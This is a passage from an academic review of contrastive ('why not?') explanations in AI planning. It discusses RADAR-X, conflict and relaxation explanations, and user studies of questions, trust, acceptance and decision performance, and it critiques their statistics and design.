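A user who learns that a foil is impossible may still want part of it, so Valmeekam and colleagues treat the foil as evidence of preferences the user hasn't stated. RADAR-X, their system for the fire chief, offers three ways to build a new plan from a rejected foil. In the firefighting example, the foil has two conflicts, one between small and big engines and one between posting on social media and addressing the media.

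The closest-plan method keeps as much of the foil as it can. For every action in the foil, the system creates a copy that also sets a marker, and a dummy action that sets the same marker, does nothing else, and has a much higher cost. The goal requires all the markers, so a planner that minimizes cost discards foil actions only where it has to. In the example, it keeps the small engines and the media address.

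But the chief may have cared more about the two actions it discarded. The planner had to drop one action from each pair, and nothing in the foil showed which ones mattered. The other two methods let the chief choose:

- **Conflict sets.** The system starts with no foil actions and tests larger and larger subsets until it has found the conflicts. It then shows the chief each conflicting pair and asks which action to remove.
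- **Largest feasible subsets.** The system starts with the whole foil and removes actions until a plan exists. It then shows the chief every subset that can't take another foil action. Here there are four, each with one kind of engine and one way of informing the public.

Each feasible subset is what remains of the foil after a minimal correction, so the two methods offer the same choices in different forms. With conflict sets, the chief makes two small decisions, whereas with feasible subsets the chief chooses once among complete sets of goals. The number of these sets doubles with each additional separate pair of conflicting goals.

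| Method | Foil with one conflict | Foil with two conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict sets | 8.34 seconds | 30.34 seconds |
| Largest feasible subsets | 9.12 seconds | 29.16 seconds |

Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how long it takes to find the closest plan. The foil with two conflicts is the chief's, which has four actions. A foil with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets even if their order is fixed, so four actions give 16 subsets and ten give 1,024. The wait could quickly become a problem as foils get longer.

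Valmeekam and colleagues hypothesize that foils reveal preferences, but they did not test this with users. Someone may ask "why not the lift?" out of curiosity, or to check that the robot knows about the lift, without wanting to use it. RADAR-X partly avoids this problem because the chief has to ask for a revised plan.

### Why the goals conflict

Telling the chief that small and big engines conflict doesn't explain why. The chief's own model may allow both, and Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that some conflict sets will need a further explanation before the chief can resolve them.

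Some participants in a study of conflict explanations also wanted to know why goals conflict. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues asked people who had planned without explanations what they would have liked to know. One wanted to know why a set of goals could not "work together", and another asked why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping.

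Some participants who did receive explanations were unsure how to read them and asked whether achieving one goal in a conflict rules out just one of the others or all of them. Eifler and colleagues answer "all", but this is true only in the sense that the others can't all be achieved together with that goal. By definition, giving up any one of them is enough to resolve the conflict. A user who misses this may think that achieving a goal means giving up far more than it does.

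One way to explain a conflict is to find the smallest change in circumstances that would remove it. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann do this for time and resource limits in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*. In their example, a rover can upload data only between times 4 and 6, and cannot upload two particular samples. The system answers that the window would have to open 3 units earlier or close 1 unit later. For the parcel robot, the equivalent answer would be that the lift would be fine if the deadline were 9 minutes instead of 8. Such answers show how much a limit would have to change, which naming the conflict alone does not.

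Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, make a similar argument about interactive systems in which users' requirements conflict. They consider it uninformative to tell users only which requirements to drop, and propose changing requirements instead.

These answers take more computation because the system has to find the conflicts again for each possible relaxation. Eifler and colleagues save time by reusing results from stricter versions of the problem. With two hours per problem, their better method for time windows solved 293 of 408 problems, compared with 205 for the version that reused nothing.

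Even so, "9 minutes would be enough" doesn't mention the access card, so a user who thinks the lift takes 4 minutes will find the answer baffling. Eifler and colleagues suggested adding intermediate plan properties to fill in the causal chain. If "don't fetch the card" were one of the goals, it would conflict with "use the lift", and the user would learn that using the lift requires fetching the card first. But a user who has never heard of the card won't think to add that goal, so someone else has to.

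*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) breaks an unsolvable task into a chain of intermediate goals and reports the first one that the agent cannot reach. If the parcel robot had to take the stairs, it could reach the door to the stairwell but not the first step. The user would know to look at the door, but would still have to find out why the robot can't get past it.

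## Studies of the questions people ask about plans

Model reconciliation, model restriction and conflict explanations can all start from a foil that the user supplies. In 2022, Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that researchers had mostly assumed users would supply one. Only a few studies have recorded what people ask when they see a plan, and their results differ widely.

### 168 questions about three plans

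Krarup and colleagues ran one of these studies to decide which questions their model restriction system should handle. They recruited 15 people with no background in planning and showed them three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each animation until they had no new questions, and wrote down their reason for each question if they had one.

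The participants asked 157 "why" questions, six "what" questions and five "how" questions, 168 in total. The instructions for the second and third animations allowed only questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which favours "why" questions. But 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation, which had no such restriction, were also "why" questions.

Krarup and colleagues then sorted the questions by foil:

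| Question | Foil | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include action A? | Leaving A out | 75 |
| Why does the plan use A at this point, and not B? | Using B | 35 |
| Why doesn't the plan include A? | Including A | 17 |
| Why doesn't A come before (or after) B? | The other order | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period? | Allowing A only in that period | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time? | Doing A earlier or later | 6 |
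| Why doesn't A happen in a certain period? | Doing A in that period | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | None | 17 |

The often-quoted figure that 90% of questions about plans are contrastive comes from the first seven rows, which total 151 questions. The last row contains the "what" and "how" questions, plus six "why" questions about other things, such as why a square in the animation changed colour.

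The 90% figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the largest class. They put a question in the second row if the participant named an action they had expected instead, and in the first or third row if the contrast was only implied or simply negated the fact. "Why did the truck go to the airport?" would count as "why did it go rather than not go?", even if the participant was wondering why the truck went there rather than to the depot, or why that truck went rather than another. Philosophers who accept plain why-questions, as Lewis did, might not count this question as contrastive.

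A stricter count would include only the 35 questions that named a replacement action, which is 21% of the total. Adding the 17 that named a missing action raises the share to 31%. Both figures may be a little high for ordinary conversation, because asking people for their reasons probably led some of them to state foils. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, then added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Without that addition, the question would have gone into the first row.

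The reading of a question also affects the answer. For a question in the first row, model restriction forbids the action and plans again. If the user was thinking of the depot, the new plan might send the truck somewhere else, and the user would have to ask again.

### Questions for household robots

A much larger study found a far lower proportion of "why" questions. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos of robots doing housework or read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Only 9.8% were "why" questions. The most common questions (21.4%) were about details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature it had cooked the food at, followed by questions about its abilities (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%).

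Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. "Why" questions had the second-lowest average rating, and questions about how the robot would handle problems or make sure it did the job correctly had the highest.

The instructions explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Wachowiak and colleagues asked participants for two questions about the robot's behaviour in each scene, then two more that went beyond that behaviour. They also asked what a robot *should* be able to answer, which invites people to think about safety and failure as well as what puzzled them.

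The questions people ask probably also depend on what they already know. Krarup and colleagues had described their scenarios in detail, and their hypothesis was only about people who know the planning model well. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot for half a minute has more basic questions. When Eifler and colleagues asked people who had planned without explanations what they would have liked to ask, thirteen wanted to clarify the rules, for example whether a truck could go back the way it came. Only three wanted to question particular actions. Krarup and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Penney and colleagues, in which over 70% of the questions people asked while assessing an agent that played the video game StarCraft were "what" questions.

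The two studies' results for "why" questions are closer than their headline figures suggest. Wachowiak and colleagues found an explicit contrast in 28% of "why" questions. In Krarup and colleagues' study, 52 of the 157 "why" questions (33%) named a replacement or a missing action. Most "why" questions in both studies therefore left the foil unstated.

Counting "why" questions can also miss foils that people express in other ways. Wachowiak and colleagues classify "Can you do that faster?" as a question about abilities, but a person who asks it is proposing an alternative to what the robot did. "Can you take the lift?" gives the parcel robot the same foil as "why not the lift?". Fouilhé and colleagues' system uses the same conflicts to answer both.

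### A choice between two questions

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether people who have an alternative plan in mind want to ask about it. They taught 35 students a simple delivery task, checked their understanding with a quiz and had each student choose a plan. All 35 chose the right plan for the task as described. The system then suggested a different plan, which was impossible under the rules the students had learned, because the researchers had withheld two facts about the task.

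Students could accept the suggestion or ask for an explanation, and 32 asked. They had to choose between two questions:

- Why did the system suggest this plan, as opposed to all others? (20 students, 62%)
- Why did the system not suggest the plan I chose? (12 students, 38%)

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a "non-trivial number" of people ask for contrastive explanations. But the students chose between two ready-made questions, so the experiment can't show how many would have raised a foil unprompted or what other questions they would have asked. It also offered only complete plans as foils, so nobody could ask about a single action. Under the definition used in this field, both questions are contrastive, since the first has every other plan as its foil.

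The students also had a special reason to choose the first question. As far as they knew, the suggested plan couldn't work, so they would naturally ask why the system had suggested it. If the plan had been possible but slower than theirs, more of them might have asked about their own plan.

The students chose a plan first, so each had a foil, which probably raised the share who asked about it. But the students had nothing at stake, and Valmeekam and colleagues expect experts planning real missions to hold stronger views and raise foils more often, though they did not test this. The sample is also too small to establish a preference for either question, since 32 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12 about one time in five.

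### Inferring the foil

Most people leave the foil unstated, so a system has to infer it or ask. In Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment, judgements of what else could have happened predicted the inferred foil better than prior expectation or similarity to the actual event did.

These three judgements overlap considerably. The correlation between prior expectation and what could have happened instead was 0.86, so the two usually pointed to the same foil. Using all three judgements together raised the explained variance only from 67% to 72%. In a second analysis, which predicted individual choices, prior expectation did worse than giving each foil equal odds, while the other two judgements did better.

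Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest that a planning system guessing a user's foil should consider both what the user expected beforehand and what the agent then did, because the agent's actions change which alternatives seem worth asking about. An obvious way to guess the foil, finding the plan that looks best in the user's model, accounts only for what the user expected.

It is unclear how far the results apply to planning. Besch and Gerstenberg told participants to assume that the questioner knew everything the participants knew, but users often ask about a plan because they know less than the planner. The fifteen scenes were also variations on only five situations. No real person had asked the questions, so the experiment measured which foil participants found most plausible but could not check whether they were right.

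Language models were less consistent. Judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 31% of the variance in the foils that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B chose and 16% for Mistral-7B, which puts both between GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Besch and Gerstenberg also counted the scenes in which a model's most frequent choice matched people's most frequent choice:

| Model | Matching scenes, out of 15 |
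|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Picking one of the three foils at random would match in five scenes on average, so Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance. Even the two larger models did badly on cross-entropy, a stricter measure that compares the whole spread of answers and on which lower scores are better. Using one half of the human participants to predict the other half scored 0.86, while Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75. Giving every foil equal probability would score 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). A model can only do worse than that by repeatedly giving very low probability to foils that many people chose.

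The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first. Newer models that reason before answering may do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state their foil when they ask a chatbot why. Winikoff similarly recommends ensuring that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user specify it.

### How people answer a contrastive question

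Another way to learn what a good answer contains is to have people write one. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 participants four planning problems, each with its best plan. They imposed two constraints on each problem, one at a time, such as using a different truck. Each constraint made the plan worse or the problem unsolvable, and participants had to explain why. The researchers supplied every foil, so the study examines only answers.

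One study examined whether people explain differences between two plans through abstraction, which means removing a detail from the problem so that it becomes less constrained. If the two plans are equally good once the detail is gone, the detail caused the difference. Suppose one truck takes longer because it is too heavy for a bridge. Without the weight limit, both trucks would take the same time, so the weight limit is the explanation.

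Two measures describe how well an abstraction α does this. Let π be the original plan and πᶜ the plan under the constraint, let π_α and πᶜ_α be the corresponding plans after the abstraction, and let D be the difference in cost between two plans. M(π) is the cost of π. The degree of convergence is

1 − D(π_α, πᶜ_α) / D(π, πᶜ),

which is 1 if the abstraction removes the whole difference. The degree of perturbation is

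D(π, π_α) / M(π),

which is 0 if the abstraction leaves the cost of the original plan unchanged.

In the parcel example, the hallway takes 6 minutes and the lift takes 9. If the lift needed no card, it would take 4 minutes and be the best route with or without the constraint. The difference disappears, so convergence is 1. But the best time also falls from 6 minutes to 4, so perturbation is 2/6, or about 0.33. Opening the stairs would leave the lift at 9 minutes, so the closed stairs don't explain why the lift is slower than the hallway.

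Participants wrote 160 explanations, and 151 of them (94%) corresponded to at least one abstraction. Like the 90% in the earlier study, this figure is partly a result of how the explanations were coded. If participants mentioned a feature of the task, the researchers, not the participants, removed it from a formal version of the problem and recorded the result as an abstraction, even if removing it didn't change the plans. Almost any explanation that mentions the task would count under this method.

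The explanations contained 265 abstractions. Of these, 159 (60%) removed the whole difference between the plans, and 127 of those also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Another 58 removed part of the difference. The other 48 were irrelevant, often because the participant had made a mistake. In a problem about a satellite, for instance, several participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite could do this while doing other things.

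Krarup and colleagues classed 123 of the explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive. One causal explanation for the satellite's longer plan was that one instrument could take only one type of image, so the satellite needed both. A descriptive one was that the plan had more steps because it used two instruments. The model restriction system shows users two plans side by side, which gives them only a descriptive explanation, whereas most participants went on to give a cause.

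The researchers had also expected people to give a single reason. Of the 151 explanations with an abstraction, 71 had one, 43 had two and 37 had three or more.

### Asking is hard

Participants in most of these studies had to produce questions or choose one, but some people don't ask any when asking is optional. Eifler and colleagues gave 50 people a tool for asking why a plan failed to meet a goal. Everyone had to ask at least one question during the practice task, but 11 asked none in the main task. One participant explained that they were "not a person who would like to ask questions".

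All 11 participants who asked no questions were using the tool for the first time. Everyone who came back for a second or third task asked questions, which may mean that practice helps, or that people who disliked the tool didn't return. Eifler and colleagues excluded the 11 from their analysis, and Fouilhé and colleagues kept only participants who had used the explanations at least once, so both sets of results describe people who were willing to ask.

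Users can also have trouble stating a foil in a form the system accepts. RADAR-X lets users speak their foil, but they have to use each action's complete name, as in "Why contact media firechief and why not contact media transportchief?" Fouilhé and colleagues' system accepts ordinary language, but lay users in the pilot study still struggled, so the final version also has buttons with one to three suggested questions. A language model writes these questions to fit the current plan.

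In the main study, 66 participants used this chat interface, and 61.7% of their questions came from the buttons. Another 65 participants had a fixed menu of questions instead. The menu group asked an average of 22.8 questions each, and the chat group 11.4. The menu group did not necessarily get more information, because a single chat question could cover many goals at once. Half of the chat group's conversations ended after one question and one reply.

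The suggestions also influenced which questions people asked. The chat group asked far more "can" questions than any other type, and Fouilhé and colleagues think this may be because the system often suggested asking whether the plan could include more goals. When a system suggests questions, researchers can't tell from its logs what users would have asked on their own.

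## Experiments on acceptance, trust and reported understanding

Many experiments on explanations ask participants whether they accept a plan, trust the agent or feel that they understand it. These answers are easy to collect, and acceptance matters because a planner is of little use if its users reject every plan. But people can trust an untrustworthy agent, or feel sure about a decision they have misunderstood.

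### Full, contrastive or no explanation

To test explanations generated from goal-plan trees, Winikoff recruited adults online and introduced them to two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue. Participants read three short scenarios about each system, describing the situation and what the system did next. One group also read a full explanation, another read a contrastive explanation, and a third read none.

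Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check, for example by agreeing that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. Winikoff removed another 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. The averages in the paper imply that 34 were in the contrastive group and 35 in each of the others. Trust was also an outcome of the experiment, so if one kind of explanation made people answer less consistently, removing those 27 may have made the groups no longer comparable.

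Six questions measured trust in each system on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the median scores:

| System | Contrastive | No explanation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two values because the paper reports the full group's medians inconsistently. Where it compares full with contrastive explanations, the medians are 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone. Where it compares full explanations with none, they are reversed. One of the passages may have swapped the names of the systems. If so, its other medians are also in the wrong rows, and the contrastive and no-explanation groups tie at 3.5 for one system. Either way, the full group has the lowest median for both systems.

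The contrastive group trusted the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.04) significantly more than the full group did. But neither group differed significantly from the people who got no explanation.

Participants also said whether the system had done what it should in each scenario. In the first two, the contrastive group was more confident of this than the full group, with average scores of 2.85 and 2.34 in the first scenario, apparently on a scale where 3 means "yes". In the third and fourth, the full group was less confident than the group with no explanation. The contrastive group never differed significantly from the group with no explanation. The differences therefore seem more likely to come from full explanations lowering confidence than from contrastive ones raising it.

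Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. They also contained a lot that participants already knew. For example, the pancake robot's full explanation for taking ingredients from a cupboard includes "I want to make pancakes", which is the stale news Lewis warned about. Kaptein and colleagues (2019), whom Winikoff cites, suggested a similar reason why explanations made people less likely to follow the advice of a health app for children with diabetes.

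Another possible problem is that the full explanations in the drone's last two scenarios mention a task to guide a first responder, although the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies. Anyone who noticed this might reasonably have trusted the drone less. The contrastive explanations did not mention that task.

Median trust in the drone also differed by half a point between men (3.5) and women (3.0), although the drone behaved identically for everyone. People who trusted technology in general tended to trust both systems more, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone, so trust scores partly depend on the participant.

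The evidence on understanding is weaker. After each scenario, participants who had read an explanation rated the statement "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision." The contrastive group gave significantly higher ratings in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). If there were no real effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Winikoff took the question from Buçinca and colleagues (2020), who argue in their title that subjective measures "can be misleading". Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario.

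### Foils nobody had in mind

At the end of the survey, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred. Each fact or goal in an explanation counts as one reason in the table.

| What the system did | Reasons in full version | Reasons in contrastive version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 (they are at home) | Contrastive |
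| Mixed them by hand | 3 | 1 (it has no mixer) | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 (it has a spatula) | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 | 1 (it wasn't there yet) | Full |
| Gave supplies to a responder | 7 | 3 | No significant preference |
| Flew towards the supply depot | 7 | 2 | No significant preference |

Length alone can't explain this pattern, since the contrastive version gave a single reason in all of the first four scenarios. Winikoff suggests that the foil explains it. In the spatula scenario, the foil was tossing the pancake to flip it. The method left out the fact that the first side was ready, because that would have been equally true if the robot had tossed it. But a participant who hadn't thought of tossing the pancake was probably wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment, and "I have a spatula" doesn't answer that.

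The same reasoning fits the charging scenario even better. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, then flew towards a charging station. Most people would want to know why it didn't guide the responder, and the reason was its low battery. The contrastive explanation instead gave the reason the drone was flying to the station rather than charging (it wasn't there yet), and left out the low battery. Of the six scenarios, this one produced the clearest preference (p = 0.000009).

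*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) makes a related argument about AI classifiers. Some classifiers use the category that the model rates closest to its answer as the foil. The paper argues that this foil reflects the model and may not match how people think about the task.

Winikoff's participants hadn't asked a question, and four of the six contrastive explanations did not name their foil. Participants who read "I did this because I have a spatula" had to guess that the alternative was tossing the pancake, though they might have found the same sentence adequate if they had asked "why the spatula rather than tossing it?" The experiment therefore tests short explanations built around a foil the researcher chose, which is a harder test for the method than a real conversation would be.

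In the spatula and charging scenarios, people preferred the full explanation when they saw both, but those who had earlier read only the full one were less confident in the system than those who had read no explanation. Winikoff notes that Amitai and colleagues (2024) also found that the explanations people prefer are not always the most effective. A designer who chooses the explanation users like best could therefore reduce their confidence in the system.

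### One answer or two

Valmeekam and colleagues also recorded whether the students in their delivery experiment accepted the system's plan. The 20 who asked why the system had suggested that plan received both of the withheld facts at once, and 42% accepted it. The 12 who asked about their own plan received one fact, which showed why their plan wouldn't work, and could then ask for the other. Of those who also received the second fact, 83% accepted the system's plan.

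Valmeekam and colleagues call this a preliminary insight and suggest that giving people all the information at once may not help them take it in. This is plausible and would favour answering one foil at a time, but the comparison is weak for several reasons.

The students chose their own question, so the groups may have differed from the start. Someone who asks "why not my plan?" may already be willing to give it up for a good reason. The students who asked about their own plan could also ask for more and receive something new, while those who asked for more after the complete explanation got nothing because they had already heard both facts.

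The percentages are also hard to convert to numbers of students. Eight students out of 20 would be 40%, and nine would be 45%. In groups of up to 20, only 5 out of 12 and 8 out of 19 round to 42%, so the full group may be missing one student. The 83% could be 10 out of 12 or 5 out of 6, depending on whether it covers everyone who asked about their own plan or only those who then asked for the second fact.

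This changes how strong the evidence is. If both kinds of explanation were equally persuasive, the chance of a gap at least as large as 10 out of 12 against 8 out of 19 would be about 3% by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. For 5 out of 6 against 8 out of 19, it would be about 16%. Even the stronger result couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of who asked for it.

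All the students had also committed to a plan before they saw the system's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* notes earlier evidence that making an initial decision affects people's acceptance of a system and their experience of using it. Acceptance might differ among users who see the system's plan first.

A better experiment would let every participant state a foil, then randomly assign them to receive both facts together or one at a time. Everyone would end up with the same information and the same number of chances to accept, so any remaining difference between the groups would come from how the system delivered the information.

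### A search-and-rescue game

In a 2018 report, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot plans a route through a damaged building, while its commander works from a map that may be out of date. Rubble may have blocked some paths, and others may have opened up. To explain its route, the robot corrects the commander's map.

In the first of two studies, 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on a map to justify 12 routes to a teammate. Twelve participants only had to show that each route worked and was the best available, and they mostly reported every difference between the two maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations, the same kind the algorithm produces.

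Most participants agreed that correcting the map was necessary to explain a route, but they were less sure that it was sufficient. Many in the first group added their own notes. Some participants compared the route with particular alternatives, and some worked out the costs, as a system that answers explicit foils would.

The second study put 27 people in the commander's position and turned the task into a game. Participants saw a map and the robot's route, and had to say whether the route was the best one or merely one that worked. They could ask for an explanation first, or pass. The scoring made blind trust expensive:

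- A correct judgement earned 50 points.
- A wrong judgement cost 20 points.
- Each explanation cost 5 points.
- Accepting a route that the robot could not carry out would cost 400 points.

Participants who asked for an explanation received one of three kinds, chosen at random for most routes: a minimally complete explanation, every difference between the maps, or only the differences that affected whether the route would work. They usually then judged the route correctly. At the end, most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study.

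The increase in trust is hard to interpret. Explanations were available to everyone, so we can't tell how much trust would have grown without them. The robot never proposed a route that it couldn't carry out, despite the warning about the 400-point penalty. People might well come to trust a robot after watching it succeed twelve times, even if it never explained anything. Participants also had to recall a change in their trust. Asking them about trust before and after the game would have measured the change more directly.

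The study also looked at routes that needed no explanation because they were already the best on the commander's map. Participants asked about these less often than about the others, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and to the effort of checking a route by hand. The exact rates are uncertain because they are based on at least 382 cases, while 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324.

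On average, the routes that looked best on the commander's map had a cost of 16 for the robot, compared with 5.5 for its own best routes, which needed an explanation of 2.5 corrections. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. A robot can avoid questions by doing what people expect, but here that would have almost tripled the cost of its routes. If acceptance were the only measure, the higher-cost routes might seem better.

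### Trust that the agent deserves

Trust that leads people to rely on an agent is useful when the agent is right and harmful when it is wrong. Researchers call trust appropriate, or warranted, when it matches the agent's reliability.

Suppose the building manager has reopened the stairs, but the parcel robot's planning model still lists them as closed. When a user asks "why not the stairs?", the robot replies that they are closed. This answer is short and relevant to the foil, and a user who doesn't know the stairs have reopened will probably accept it and trust the robot more. The user would have been better off getting no explanation and checking the stairs.

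None of the methods for answering a foil prevents this, because they all rely on the agent's planning model. Model reconciliation also replaces the user's beliefs with the agent's, which makes the problem worse when the user was right.

Trust can also rise without protecting people's interests, as it did when Caglar and colleagues told participants why the robot's route passed the adverts.

Krarup and colleagues report that a second user study demonstrated the benefits of their model restriction system. But an explanation can also be useful by lowering trust. When a foil leads to a better plan than the original, the user should trust the planner's next plan a little less. On a questionnaire where higher trust counts as success, the explanation would appear to have failed.

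Winikoff describes the systems in the pancake and drone experiment as trustworthy, so higher trust in them was appropriate. But because every scenario showed a system acting sensibly, a participant who believed that machines are always right would have scored perfectly on the question about correctness. The results therefore can't show whether contrastive explanations would have helped people notice a mistake or made them more comfortable with one.

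To find out, a study needs both good and bad plans, and the researchers must know which are which. They also need a group that receives no explanation. Let *a* be the share of plans that people accept. The effect of an explanation on people's ability to tell good plans from bad is then

(*a*(good, explained) − *a*(good, unexplained)) − (*a*(bad, explained) − *a*(bad, unexplained)).

Suppose people accept 60% of good plans and 40% of bad ones without an explanation. One kind of explanation raises these figures to 80% and 60%. It makes people more willing to accept plans but no better at judging them, so its score is 0. Another kind raises acceptance of good plans to 80% and lowers acceptance of bad ones to 20%, for a score of 40 percentage points. An experiment that included only good plans would show the same 20-point rise for both. Trust ratings can replace acceptance in the formula if participants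 rate each plan or agent separately.

The bad plans should also fail in different ways. If the planner has stopped at a poor plan, comparing it with the foil may reveal the problem. If the planning model is out of date, the explanation will contain the same error, and only someone who has information the model lacks can catch it. Some participants would therefore need that information, like a user who has just walked down the reopened stairs.

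It would also help to give one group a reply of similar length that contains no relevant reason. Otherwise, trust might rise simply because participants got a reply.

The search-and-rescue game came close to this design. Participants had a reason to be careful, could ask for explanations and expected that some routes might fail. To test whether the extra trust was warranted, Chakraborti and colleagues could have added a few routes that did fail, a group without explanations and a trust rating after each route.

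## Experiments on decisions and task performance

An explanation can convince people without improving their decisions. Some researchers therefore give participants a task with a known best answer, such as finding the most valuable plan or spotting a faulty one, and score how well they do.

### Asking "why not?" to find a better plan

In 2021, Eifler and colleagues tested conflict explanations on people recruited online, using three planning domains. In Parent's Afternoon, a parent fits shopping and the family's activities into one afternoon. In Transport, two trucks deliver five packages on limited fuel. In Rovers, a Mars rover collects and uploads data with limited power and time.

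Each domain had 13 to 15 goals, each worth a fixed number of points, and no plan could achieve all of them. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose some goals, see whether a plan could achieve them, and revise their choice. Everyone earned £5, plus a bonus of £1.50 for reaching 60% of the maximum score, £2 for 80% or £2.50 for 100%. Half of the 40 people in each domain could also ask why a plan left out a goal, and the system replied with the goals they would have to give up to achieve it.

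The plans and explanations were not based on the points, so participants had to decide for themselves which sacrifices were worthwhile. Eifler and colleagues used points to give participants a reason to study the conflicts, and they acknowledge that existing algorithms could have maximized the score directly. The experiment therefore doesn't test the method's main purpose, which is to help people who are still working out what they want.

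A year later, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported a larger version of the experiment in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, with 100 people per domain. The table shows when the group that could ask questions did better.

| Domain | Conflicts | 40 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 25 | Throughout, and largest of the three | Significant throughout |
| Transport | 37 | After 12 minutes | Significant from 15 minutes |
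| Rovers | 102 | Before 21 minutes | Not significant |

In the larger Rovers experiment, the group without explanations had caught up by the end (p = 0.88 for the difference in average score). Eifler and colleagues think the difficulty of the tasks explains much of the pattern. In the first study's Transport task, people without explanations reached 60% of the maximum within 6 minutes, so they needed little help early on. In Rovers, both groups had reached only about 80% after half an hour.

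Experience with the tool also seemed to matter. Participants could return for later domains, always in the same group, and Rovers came last. In the first study, returning participants did better at Rovers than newcomers, and explanations gave them a larger advantage, but that comparison involved only seven people with explanations and ten without. In the larger study, returning participants with explanations again had the higher average throughout, but the difference was not significant. People chose whether to return, so those who did may have been more motivated or better at the task from the start.

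In the first study, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The correlations were 0.30 in Transport, 0.33 in Parent's Afternoon and 0.30 in Rovers, but none were significant (p = 0.15 to 0.20). With 20 people in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study was too small to confirm a relationship of this size. The three results are also not fully independent evidence, because many of the same people took part in more than one domain.

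### Leaving out people who asked nothing

Both versions of the study excluded anyone who had the explanation tool but never used it, about a quarter of first-time users. The group without the tool had no equivalent exclusion. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, and removing a certain kind of person from only one of them undoes that.

Suppose the explanations have no effect, and that in each group three quarters of participants are keen and score 80%, while the rest are not keen and score 50%. The group without the tool averages 72.5%. In the group with the tool, the participants who are not keen ask no questions. If the researchers exclude everyone who asked no questions, that group averages 80%, and the explanations would appear to add 7.5 percentage points.

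The bias could also go the other way, if the people who asked nothing were confident planners who didn't need help. Eifler and colleagues don't report those people's scores, so we can't tell which direction is more likely.

In the first study, the rule excluded nine of the 29 newcomers with explanations in Transport and nobody in Parent's Afternoon. The exclusions could still have affected the strong result in Parent's Afternoon, because 14 of the 20 people with explanations in that domain were returning from Transport, where the exclusions had already taken place.

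A fairer analysis would compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they asked questions. If the tool has no effect on people who don't use it, the average gain among users is the overall gain divided by the share of people who used it. For example, if 75% of people asked questions and the overall gain was 6 points, the average gain among those who asked would be 8 points.

### A chat interface against a menu

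In their 2026 comparison of a chat interface and a fixed menu of questions, Fouilhé and colleagues also scored the plans the 131 participants made. The task was a harder version of Parent's Afternoon with a 15-minute limit and a maximum score of 27.

| | Chat | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Correlation between questions and score | 0.33 (p = 0.007) | −0.16 (p = 0.20) |

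The scores were nearly equal. Individuals varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from a chat advantage of about 1.8 points to a menu advantage of about 1.2 points. The chat group rated its interface significantly higher for helping to improve plans and for making the task easier. Its members asked half as many questions as the menu group, but these led to an average of about 42 solver requests per person.

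Asking more questions was associated with significantly better plans only in the chat group. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people benefit more from chat when they engage with it. But participants chose how many questions to ask, so there are other possible explanations. Those determined to win the bonus may have both asked more questions and thought harder about the plan. Good planners may have known which questions were worth asking. Making progress may also have kept people interested and asking questions.

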